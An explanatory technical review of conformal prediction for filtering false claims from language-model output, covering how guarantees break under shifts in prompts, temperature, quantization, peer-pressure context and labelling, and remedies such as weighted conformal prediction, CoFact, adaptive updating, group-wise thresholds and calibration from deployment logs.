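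Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate d, the distance between calibration and test data, in practice, because the test cases have no labels. Prompts alone do give a minimum value for d. Given equal numbers of prompts from two sources, the best possible classifier names the right source with probability (1 + d)/2. If a classifier can tell templated requests for biographies from users' messages 95% of the time, d is at least 0.9, and the limit on the error rate is 100%. Most curated sets are probably about as easy to tell from user traffic.

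*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method that includes conformal calibration, uses a few features instead of the full text to estimate the distance. The features are how often the model solves a problem, how much its responses vary in length, and how many words a prompt shares with the calibration prompts. Qwen2.5-7B was calibrated on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at a nominal success rate of 88%, and then tested on other subjects, up to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Of the four matching conditions (prompts, context, model configuration and labelling standard), the change of subject mainly violates the prompt condition. The success rate stayed well above the minimum calculated from the estimated distance.

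A distance measured on a few features can never exceed the full distance and may be far smaller, so the calculated minimum is guaranteed only if those features capture everything that affects the errors. Measuring the solve rate also requires known answers, which a developer doesn't have for live prompts.

Lin and colleagues got a worse result in another test that changed only the prompts. They found that standard calibration tends to fall short when calibration and test questions come from different subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

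### Why only the scores matter

User prompts can differ from calibration prompts without raising the error rate. A claim filter fails on a response exactly when the response's safe threshold (the lowest threshold at which every kept claim is true) lies above the filter's threshold. The error rate is therefore the share of traffic whose safe thresholds lie above the filter's, and a change in prompts affects it only by changing that share. A developer could in principle measure d between the distributions of safe thresholds in the calibration set and in user traffic. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the cases themselves, and it may be much smaller.

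For example, no templated set contains the prompt "ada lovelace bio pls", but if the model writes the same biography as it would for the template, the safe threshold is the same. A calibration set with only scientists could even work for prompts about composers, provided the model knew both groups equally well and the scores separated true claims from false ones equally well.

A software change can also shift every score even when users keep sending exactly the same prompts, and monitoring the prompts will not reveal it. Telling harmless differences from harmful ones is expensive, because calculating a safe threshold requires labelled claims.

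### The same questions with different settings

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) changes only the settings under which a model runs, using tasks with a fixed list of candidate answers. On these tasks, conformal prediction keeps every candidate whose probability passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of questions for which the correct answer is kept. A target of 90% coverage corresponds to α = 0.1.

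They tested eight models with at most about 7 billion parameters under twelve configurations, which combined three levels of quantization (storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory) with four temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its preferred answer. The questions, the trained models and the prompt templates stayed the same throughout. The table shows average coverage across the eight models when they ran in a 4-bit format at the lowest temperature, 0.5:

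| Dataset | Calibrated on the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models still fell below the target under the worst calibration choice. The calibration sets had 2,500 to 8,000 questions, so the shortfalls are far too large to be sampling noise.

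Temperature can change the error rate even when the model's ranking of answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and the correct one 20% at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the correct answer drops to about 6%. A rule that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 10% includes the correct answer at temperature 1 but excludes it at 0.5. At temperature 2, the ratio is 2:1 and the correct answer gets 33%. A threshold set at a high temperature is therefore too strict at a low one, while a threshold set at a low temperature gives more coverage than the developer asked for when users choose a higher one.

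Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem on its own. The evidence for temperature is strong, but these averages are weak evidence for quantization because nine of the eleven mismatched configurations also differ in temperature.

The losses also vary so much between models that no single correction would make up for them. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under mismatched calibration ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Averaged over all four deployment temperatures, coverage under the worst calibration choice was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

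The audit violates only the condition on model configuration. It is directly relevant to deployed systems because operators change these settings to save memory or increase speed. The audit does not test free text, but a claim filter that scores claims by agreement between samples would probably err in the same direction. At a lower temperature, the samples repeat each other more often, so false claims get higher agreement scores and more of them pass the old threshold.

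### The same questions with other people's answers

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, kept the questions and models fixed and changed the context. They added to the prompt a fabricated conversation in which "peers" with human names gave their answers over six turns. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Hu and Su set the threshold using the same models' answers without peers, again with a target of 90%.

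When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. When they disagreed with each other, or all gave the correct answer, it rose to about 94%. In one run with unanimous wrong peers, the correct answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for 3.2%. The difference, 16.6 points, is exactly the fall in coverage, and Hu and Su prove that the two must be equal. Coverage changes only when the correct answer's score crosses the threshold, so even a large change in scores has no effect if they stay on the same side.

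With a separate threshold for each model, coverage when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Even for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, coverage fell to 63%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage averaged 69.8%.

Coverage can also fall much further on some questions than it does on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of questions whose correct answers had barely made it into the prediction set. Coverage of those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. Even Gemma, which met its target overall, covered only 71% of the questions in its own borderline tenth.

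Users of an assistant often supply similar context. Someone may write that her doctor and her sister both think she has a thyroid problem, or paste in a web page that contains a mistake. Few messages apply as much pressure as six unanimous peers, though, and the study doesn't estimate how common such messages are. If a random 10% of traffic showed the full effect, overall coverage would drop only from 90% to about 88.4%.

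But users are unlikely to apply pressure to a random 10% of questions. Hu and Su also simulated an attacker who applies pressure to the tenth of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, and overall coverage fell to 86.0%. Ordinary users aren't attackers, but they probably mention wrong beliefs more often on subjects that many people get wrong, and the model may well be unsure about those subjects too. So the true loss of coverage for a given amount of pressure could lie between the losses from random and targeted pressure.

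### The claim filter under changed conditions

Both of those studies used questions with listed answers. Chen and colleagues tested the claim filter itself on FActScore biographies, MATH and Natural Questions. They calibrated it once on fifty human-labelled items from Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data and once on fifty responses from the open model under test. They then measured how often filtered responses contained no false claim.

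With the GPT-4 data, Qwen3-4B could miss its target, especially a strict one, and it missed by a wide margin on MATH. Llama-3.2-3B often missed its target on all three datasets. SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, missed mostly on Natural Questions and MATH. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers must collect calibration data from the same generator and scorer they will deploy.

The recommendation is sound, but the experiment changed the context and the labelling as well as the model. GPT-4 answered without reference texts and people labelled its claims, while the open models received reference texts and gpt-5-nano labelled their claims. The comparison therefore breaks the conditions on context, labelling and model configuration, and it can't show how much each contributed.

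Changing the labeller alone could shift the error rate considerably. On 200 biography claims, gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model judges about as well as a person, but these figures also mean that a new labeller changes roughly a quarter of the labels. If disagreements were independent, nearly three-quarters of responses with five surviving claims would contain at least one claim on which the two labellers disagreed, and one changed label can turn a success into a failure. Claims that survive a filter are presumably less disputed than average, so the real effect should be smaller.

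In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with false ones written by gpt-5-nano. They kept only false claims that a language model classified as something it might have produced. With an unaltered calibration set, the share of responses free of false claims dropped sharply as the replacement rate rose. On MATH, the drop was steep even at 10%.

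The drop is steep because a response fails if even one false claim gets through the filter. Suppose a response has 20 true claims and the filter lets through one false claim in five. Replacing 10% of the claims with false ones adds two falsehoods, and the response then fails 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Replacing 25% adds five and raises the failure rate to 67%, and replacing 50% adds ten and raises it to 89%.

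Chen and colleagues edited the responses and left the questions alone, which is equivalent to switching to a less truthful model, so the broken condition is again model configuration. The experiment is also relevant to changes in prompts, because harder questions from users would raise the share of false claims too. However, the experiment is close to a worst case because the researchers selected convincing falsehoods. Falsehoods that a model produces about an obscure person may be easier to catch if they vary from one sample to the next.

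### The distance to live users

None of these experiments calibrated on a benchmark and then measured errors on live traffic. Natural Questions contains real search queries, but Chen and colleagues used it for both calibration and testing. CoFact, a reweighting method outside this group, is an exception because its developers also tested it on real user prompts. The studies show that a guarantee can fail by 15 or even 40 percentage points when one of its conditions doesn't hold, but they don't predict how large the failure would be for a particular assistant.

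It is uncertain even whether the error rate would rise or fall. Many people ask an assistant easier questions than a benchmark contains. Competition mathematics, for example, is much harder than most of the arithmetic they need. If rare questions made up only 5% of traffic in the opening example, the error rate would be 6.25%, well below the target. The filter would then be stricter than necessary and would delete true claims needlessly.

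Live use also changes all four conditions at once. Easier questions might partly offset the effect of a lower temperature, or longer conversations might make it worse. Because the losses depend on how many cases cross a threshold, a developer can't just add up figures from separate studies. The models tested here are mostly small and open. A frontier model with better scores could lose less, although the Qwen2.5-32B results are a reason not to assume so.

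### What it costs to hold the target

Some filters kept their guarantee when conditions changed. Chen and colleagues tried scorers based on entailment, which use a small model to check whether a reference text supports each claim. With Qwen3-4B, some of these scorers met the target even when calibrated on the GPT-4 data, but they did so by deleting a much larger share of the true claims. The same scorers did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so a developer can't pick one for its robustness without testing it on the model they plan to use.

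Injected falsehoods led to the same trade-off. At very strict targets, the share of responses free of false claims could recover, but few true claims survived. Chen and colleagues also added falsehoods to the calibration set to match the 25% in the test responses. The filter then met its target but returned many more empty responses. With 10% falsehoods in the calibration set, the filter fell far below its target, and with 50% it was stricter than necessary.

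The responses are empty because convincing falsehoods score about as high as true claims, so a threshold that removes the falsehoods also removes most of the true claims. More calibration data would not help, because the scores don't separate true claims from convincing false ones.

In multiple-choice tasks, the equivalent of an empty response is a set that contains nearly every option. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by using thresholds designed to hold across all twelve configurations. But on one dataset, their most cautious method increased Qwen2.5-3B's average set size from 1.5 options to almost 5.

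Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by recalibrating on prompts that contained the wrong peers, which increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. They also considered a system that acts alone when only one option remains and otherwise passes the question to a person. The share of questions on which it acted alone fell from 44.6% without peers to 3.6% with peers and the new threshold.

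## Reweighting a calibration set toward live traffic

If rare questions make up 20% of a calibration set but 60% of user traffic, the developer may not need to label a new set. They can give each rare question more weight and each common one less when they compute the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) showed how to do this without losing the coverage guarantee. The method, weighted conformal prediction, corrects wrong proportions, but it needs labelled examples of every kind of question that users send.

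### The weighted threshold

Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its density ratio. Common questions fall from 80% of the set to 40% of traffic, so each one gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Rare questions rise from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. The new question also gets the weight of its kind, and the rule counts it in advance as a failure. The filter then uses the lowest threshold for which

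(weight of calibration cases above the threshold + weight of the new question) / (total calibration weight + weight of the new question) ≤ α.

A case is above the threshold if its safe threshold is higher than the filter's, so the filter fails on it. If every weight is 1, the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary one.

Suppose the set has 80 common and 20 rare questions, for a total weight of 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100. These ten questions have the highest safe thresholds:

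| Rank from the top | Kind | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Rare | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Common | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Rare | 3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | Common | 0.5 | 10 |
| 6 | Rare | 3 | 13 |
| 7 | Rare | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | Common | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 9 | Rare | 3 | 19.5 |
| 10 | Common | 0.5 | 20 |

At α = 0.1, the ordinary filter uses the tenth value and fails on the nine questions above it. Those nine carry 19.5 of the 100 units of weight, so the filter would fail on about 20% of traffic. The weighted rule allows fewer failures. For a new rare question, three failures give (6.5 + 3)/103 = 9.2% and four give 12.1%, so the filter uses the fourth value. For a new common question, four failures give (9.5 + 0.5)/100.5 = 9.95%, just under the 10% limit, so the filter uses the fifth value.

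A shift changes only one step of the proof. The chance that a given case is the new question becomes proportional to its weight, instead of being equal for all n+1 cases. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant makes no difference, so the developer needs only relative frequencies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates the method with a similar two-group example, in which the unweighted threshold is too low because the calibration data come mostly from the group with lower scores.

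Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test cases matched the calibration cases and 82.2% when they resampled the test cases to create a shift. Weighting brought the average back to 90.8%, but they knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

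### How many labels the weights leave

Coverage also varied more from split to split after weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the threshold. A common rule of thumb measures this loss by the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50, so the developer's 100 labels give a threshold about as stable as 50 labels would without a shift. If traffic consisted entirely of rare questions, the effective sample size would be 20, the number of rare questions in the set.

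With too few labels, the rule can fail to return a usable threshold. Suppose the set has only 16 common and 4 rare questions, with a total weight of 20. A new rare question then accounts for 3/23, or 13%, of the weight by itself. This is over the 10% limit, so the filter has to delete the entire response to maintain the guarantee.

One underrepresented type of question can cause a similar problem in a much larger set. If only one of 1,000 calibration questions is about law but 5% of traffic is, that question gets a weight of 50. The effective sample size falls to about 294, and if the response to that question fails, it uses up half of the 10% error allowance.

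The guarantee again averages over calibration sets, while a developer has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds how poor coverage can be with an individual set. The bound depends on a variance measure rather than on the largest density ratio, B. This measure combines the chi-squared divergence with the average ratio over the share α of traffic where the ratio is highest. The chi-squared divergence equals the average squared weight minus 1 and is closely related to the effective sample size. In the law example, where α is one tenth, the average ratio over that share is about 25, because half of that traffic has a ratio of 50 and the rest has a ratio of about 1.

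### What has to stay the same

The first of weighted conformal prediction's two assumptions is covariate shift, which means that the mix of prompts and responses may change, but the chance that a given claim in a given response is true must not. News can break this assumption. If a calibration response names a health minister who has since resigned, the response is now false, and reweighting the prompt cannot correct the old label.

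If the developer only sorts prompts into kinds, reweighting works only if the error rate within each kind also stays the same. The developer may not be able to tell from the prompts alone that it has changed.

The second assumption is that every kind of prompt in traffic also occurs in the calibration set. If the set has no photographs, a photograph's density ratio is infinite. Applied strictly, the rule would give a new photograph all the weight and delete the response, which is reasonable when there is no evidence. But software that estimates ratios will usually return a finite number, so the developer will get a plausible-looking threshold based entirely on text. Weighting also can't help with stories and other requests that have no factual label.

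### Estimating the ratios from prompts

The developer has to estimate the density ratios, and Tibshirani and colleagues suggest doing so from a large sample of unlabelled test cases. One way is to train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from live ones. If the two groups are the same size, the estimated ratio for a prompt is the classifier's probability that it is live divided by its probability that it is from the calibration set. In the earlier example, an ideal classifier would give a rare question a 75% chance of being live, so its density ratio would be 0.75/0.25 = 3.

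Reweighting with a classifier works badly when the classifier can tell calibration prompts from live ones too easily. If every calibration prompt follows a template and no live prompt does, the classifier will separate them almost perfectly, and the ratios will be close to zero for the calibration prompts and very large for the live ones. The developer needs features that capture everything that affects the error rate but ignore other differences in wording.

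Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw text. Their method, Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier then estimates the ratios from the embeddings. A new prompt can still get a weight so large that the method would have to keep every possible answer, so DS-CP replaces that weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

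The replacement keeps the output useful but removes a safeguard. In the original method, a prompt unlike anything in the calibration set pushes the threshold to its most cautious value, whereas DS-CP gives that prompt the same threshold as every other prompt in the batch. DS-CP is still more cautious when the effective sample size, n_eff, is small. Lin and colleagues prove that the share of weight counted as failure in advance lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), or between about 2% and 12% for n_eff = 50.

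Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, sorted into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, with a target coverage of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half the pairs. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and made large shortfalls less common, with modestly larger answer sets. Coverage improved most on the pairs where the standard method had done worst. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so it gives no exact figure for the average gain.

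It is less clear that better weights produced the gains. A set of law questions contains no physics questions, so the second assumption fails for many of these pairs on any ordinary reading. The method can still work if questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but the lower bound on coverage shrinks as those distributions diverge. DS-CP also adds caution when the two subjects differ greatly, and that alone would raise coverage most on the worst pairs. When Lin and colleagues reduced this caution below its default, coverage could fall short on pairs with a large shift, so the caution appears to account for part of the gains.

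DS-CP also needs a batch of live prompts before it can set a threshold. Lin and colleagues say open-ended answers would require new scores and tests. Exam questions on two different subjects are probably much more alike than an exam question and a user's message to an assistant.

### CoFact and a changing stream of prompts

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to the claim filter and updates the weights as traffic changes. It assumes that the developer has a labelled calibration set and then receives a stream of unlabelled prompts. For each prompt, the system generates a response, splits it into claims, updates its estimate of the density ratios, and computes a weighted threshold for that response.

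An estimate based on the last few prompts is noisy, but one based on thousands is out of date. CoFact therefore runs several estimators at once, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 prompts and so on. It averages their estimates, giving more weight to estimators that have recently done well at telling calibration cases from live ones. CoFact can do all this without knowing whether a claim is true.

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between α and the average error rate over T prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem puts the gap at no more than

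max{(V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T} + 1/√n,

where n is the number of calibration cases and V adds up how much the distribution changes from each prompt to the next. A complete replacement of one kind of traffic by another adds 2 to V. The proof in their appendix, however, arrives at an exponent of 1/3 rather than 2/3, which makes the bound considerably weaker. If traffic changes completely but gradually over 2,000 prompts, V/T is 0.001. The first term is then 0.01 with the printed exponent and 0.1 with the one the proof supports.

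The bound approaches zero only if V grows more slowly than T. If users' interests keep changing at the same pace, V/T stays constant, and a longer run doesn't help. The proof also assumes that the true density ratio is bounded and is an exponential function of a weighted sum of the chosen features. The result covers the average over the whole run, so the error can be high in a given week even if the average for the year is low. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold over shorter periods.

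The first test of CoFact used simulated drift over 2,000 steps, with a target of 90% of responses free of false claims. The medical questions in MedLFQA drifted toward longer responses, and the biographies in WikiData (the Wikipedia set from Cherian and colleagues) drifted toward people whose pages get fewer views. The drift followed four patterns, including a gradual change and sudden switches. The ranges below cover all four.

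| Method | MedLFQA: responses with no false claim | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: responses with no false claim | WikiData: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard claim filter | 80.8–82.8% | 91% | 87.5–88.4% | 78% |
| Group-wise method of Cherian and colleagues | 93.7–94.9% | 36–40% | 71.6–72.6% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89.4–90.0% | 71–72% | 89.5–89.7% | 75% |

CoFact came within a percentage point of the target in every case. On MedLFQA, it gained roughly 8 points over the standard filter by deleting about 20% more of the claims. On WikiData, the standard filter was already close to the target, so CoFact deleted only about 3% more.

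The simulation favours CoFact in one respect, because Hu and colleagues created the drift by resampling questions with weights of the same exponential form that CoFact's estimator assumes. There is no reason to expect real traffic to follow that form.

A comparison with fixed weights also casts some doubt on why CoFact did so well. Following Tibshirani and colleagues, the CoFact paper estimated one set of weights from all the test cases at once, which a live system couldn't do. On MedLFQA, this raised the share of responses without false claims to only about 85%. The paper then repeated the test with a constant shift, so there was no drift to track. Fixed weights reached 85.9% and kept 86% of claims, while CoFact reached 90.4% and kept 71%. At least some of CoFact's advantage must therefore come from something other than tracking drift, perhaps just a more cautious filter.

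### WildChat+

Hu and colleagues also built a test set, WildChat+, from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o-mini selected prompts that could be answered from Wikipedia, GPT-4o named the relevant articles, and a language model checked each claim in the responses against passages from those articles. Because annotation was expensive, they labelled a random sample of 1,450 of the selected prompts. The mix of topics in WildChat+ changed visibly over time.

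The methods were calibrated on the earlier half of the conversations and tested on the later half, which imitates deployment much better than a random split does. The standard filter stayed below the 90% target. CoFact also fell short during the first 50 steps, when it had seen few new prompts, but came close to the target after about step 150. The group-wise method kept more claims but let through considerably more false ones.

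This is encouraging, though the test is small. Hu and colleagues plot the error rate over a moving window of about 100 prompts, and at a true rate of 90%, the rate in one window would vary by about 3 percentage points by chance. A service that restarted CoFact after every model update would also repeat the early shortfall each time, and a small deployment might never get past it.

The Wikipedia filter is the larger limitation. It excludes requests to edit an email, fix a program, summarise an attached contract or plan a week's meals, and probably many questions about prices, local businesses or recent news. The WildChat+ result therefore covers only factual questions that GPT-4o-mini considers answerable from Wikipedia, and a developer can't use it to claim that 90% of an assistant's responses contain no false claims. A deployed system would have to run the same selection on live traffic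 before applying the bound.

Even within that narrow range, the labels can be debatable. Hu and colleagues show an example in which CoFact deleted the description "open-source" from a response about Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. They present the deletion as a success and call the description a hallucination. Many programmers would accept the description, because Microsoft publishes most of the editor's source code under an open licence, though it distributes the finished product under a proprietary one.

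### Correcting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't estimate density ratios at all. It adjusts a working error rate after every response:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − error),

where the error is 1 if the response contained a false claim and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the step. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers the working α by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel out one failure, so over a long run the error rate settles near 10%. This works whatever the cause of the change. A new temperature setting, a change of topic and an outdated fact all show up as errors, and the threshold responds.

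The method requires data on whether each response was correct, which chat systems rarely have. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a user who asks an assistant about a drug interaction usually reads the answer and leaves. Checking every claim in the answer would take an annotator longer than the conversation took.

User complaints are a poor measure of the error rate because many errors go unreported. If users report one in ten false responses and the system counts the rest as correct, the recorded error rate stays below 10% unless every response is false. A system that loosens its filter whenever the recorded rate is below 10% will therefore keep loosening it until it removes nothing.

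Hu and colleagues nevertheless tested adaptive conformal inference by giving it the true labels. With a well-chosen step size, it did about as well as CoFact. With a step size of γ = 0.005, which they say the original paper recommends, it overshot the target on MedLFQA. At least 97% of responses were free of false claims, but the filter kept only 15% to 27% of the claims. They also tested a version designed for noisy labels. With 5% to 20% of the labels wrong, it stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target on MedLFQA but kept only about a quarter to a third of the claims. That version requires the developer to know how often the labels are wrong, which would be hard to establish if the labels came from complaints.

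### Guarantees for every group

A developer can avoid estimating the mix of traffic by keeping the error rate at or below the target α for each kind of prompt separately. The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of traffic, so if no group's rate exceeds α, the overall rate can't exceed it, whatever the shares are. Rare questions could go from 20% of traffic to 60% without requiring recalibration, provided the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.

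Setting separate thresholds for the 80 common and 20 rare questions gives a different result from weighting. At α = 0.1, the ordinary rule allows one failure among the 20 rare questions, so their threshold is the second value in the table, which is stricter than the fourth value that weighting gave. The rule allows seven failures among the 80 common questions, but only four of those questions appear in the table, so their threshold lies below all ten values. Users therefore see more responses to common questions than under either the weighted or the ordinary filter, and fewer responses to rare ones.

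Real groups overlap. For example, a question can be about medicine, be written in Portuguese and refer to an earlier turn. Cherian and colleagues handle this by making the threshold a function of the prompt's features. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses the same approach, which guarantees the target for all traffic whose density ratio can be written as a non-negative weighted sum of the chosen features. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, which protects against one shift that the developer has to know, the group-wise approach protects against every shift in a family that the developer has to choose in advance.

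Neither approach can guarantee the target for each individual prompt, which Ye and colleagues note is impossible with a finite sample unless one makes further assumptions. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control, doesn't delete claims as the claim filter does. It samples several answers to a question and returns a set that should contain at least one correct answer. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold failed more often than the 10% target on hard prompts and less often on easy ones, while their method stayed close to 10% at every level. It did this by accepting lower-scoring answers to hard prompts. The user then has to do extra reading to work out which answer is right.

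The claim filter can delete a great deal of text. On MedLFQA, the group-wise method of Cherian and colleagues kept fewer than half as many claims as the standard filter. It also exceeded the target by about 4 points, so some of that deletion was unnecessary.

On WikiData, by contrast, only about 72% of the group-wise method's responses were free of false claims, well below the standard filter's 88%. The drift was toward less-viewed pages, the kind of unevenness Cherian and colleagues designed their method to address. Hu and colleagues conclude that group-wise guarantees are not enough when traffic changes. But the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it could not have fallen to 72% if every group had met the target and the cases within each group had stayed the same. Either the groups didn't capture the drift, the cases within them changed, or the method was set up incorrectly.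 Hu and colleagues used Cherian and colleagues' code but give no error rates by group, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The result doesn't refute the group-wise approach, but it is a good reason to test a group-wise filter on shifted data before relying on it.

For an assistant whose traffic changes often, calibrating by group seems safer, because the developer doesn't have to keep re-estimating ratios. But the groups have to be narrow enough that the mix of questions in each stays the same. "Medical questions" is probably too broad, since it would combine exam questions with worried messages from parents. Narrower groups need more labels in total. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine labelled questions, and with only nine the filter has to be strict enough for all nine questions. Fifty groups with 100 labelled questions each would take 5,000 labels, more than three times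 as many prompts as Hu and colleagues annotated for WildChat+.

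## Drawing a calibration set from deployment logs

A developer that already runs an assistant can label a sample of its own traffic instead of reweighting a benchmark. The sample comes from the deployment log, the stored record of conversations with the system. If the developer draws cases at random from last month's log, and next month's users send the same mix of prompts, there are no density ratios to estimate. The procedure has seven steps:

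1. Fix the product, the period and the sampling frame, which is the part of user traffic that the developer can actually sample.
2. Draw conversations from the frame, either at random or separately within groups (strata).
3. Generate a new answer with the current model, since stored answers often come from an older one.
4. Label the new answers.
5. Weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection.
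6. Compute the threshold.
7. Set a date for repeating the work.

OpenAI has carried out the first four steps on a large scale for a different purpose. Its method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often that model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical account, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) is a shorter summary. The method does not set a threshold or give a conformal guarantee, but its errors are good evidence of what can go wrong when a developer calibrates on logs.

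### Product, period and frame

Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning ("Thinking") models of the GPT-5 series, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Enterprise accounts, employees, Codex and requests from other software, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. The sample could therefore include a contract pasted into the chat but not one attached as a PDF. A threshold calibrated on this sample would carry a guarantee only for conversations that could have been included.

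The sampling period matters because use changes even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median type of misbehaviour, rates varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between successive models' deployments. Changes in use may not fully explain this, since OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during deployments. The researchers sampled long periods but later thought the most recent traffic might have been better. However, a short period can miss seasonal use. A log from August, for example, probably contains little homework.

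### Drawing the conversations

The developer has to decide whether the bound should weight all responses equally or all conversations equally. Suppose half of all conversations have one response and half have nine, and the filter fails on 5% of responses in the short ones and 15% in the long ones. Nine-tenths of responses are in long conversations, so the error rate per response is 14%. Drawing conversations at random and taking one response from each gives an unweighted rate of 10%. Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) drew conversations uniformly and regenerated only the last response in each. Last responses are a poor basis for a bound on all responses if people tend to stop once they have a good answer.

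Responses from the same conversation also tend to succeed or fail together. If a developer takes ten responses from each of 100 conversations, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270 independent ones. It is safer to take one random response from each conversation and, if the bound is meant to apply per response, to weight each one by the number of responses in its conversation. A few very heavy users can cause the same problem.

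Sampling by stratum lets a developer study rare cases, but the developer must then weight the results to match traffic. Suppose users flag 2% of conversations as containing an error, and the developer makes flagged conversations half of a 1,000-case set. If the filter fails on 30% of flagged cases and 8% of the others, its error rate is 19% in the set but 8.4% in traffic. A threshold based on the unweighted results would be too strict. Oversampling easy cases, such as short questions that annotators can finish quickly, would make it too lax.

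The correct weights here are 0.04 for flagged cases and 1.96 for the rest. The developer knows them exactly because it chose the sampling rates, whereas the density ratios in weighted conformal prediction usually must be estimated. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 520.

Weighting can't make a calibration set representative if the set contains only hard cases. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include "Production Benchmarks" made from difficult conversations. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

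The benchmarks don't even preserve the relative frequency of different failures. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed responses to 16.9% of the benchmark's prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. Williams and colleagues found that sexual violations were about eight times as common as violent ones in production, at 110 and 14 per 100,000 responses respectively.

### How many cases to draw

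For independent cases with equal weights, the filter's true error rate varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about

√(α(1−α)/(n+2)).

To halve the scatter, the developer needs roughly four times as many labels. The table gives figures for α = 0.1:

| Labelled cases | Standard deviation of the true error rate | Failures the ordinary rule allows | Failures allowed for 95% confidence |
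|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 19 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 99 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 499 | 464 |

The last column gives the number of failures a developer can allow if it wants at least 95% confidence that the filter from its own calibration set errs on no more than 10% of traffic. These limits come from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 84 or fewer failures only about 5% of the time. With 50 cases, requiring this confidence lowers the limit from four failures to one, so the filter probably removes a lot more text. With 5,000 cases, it makes little difference.

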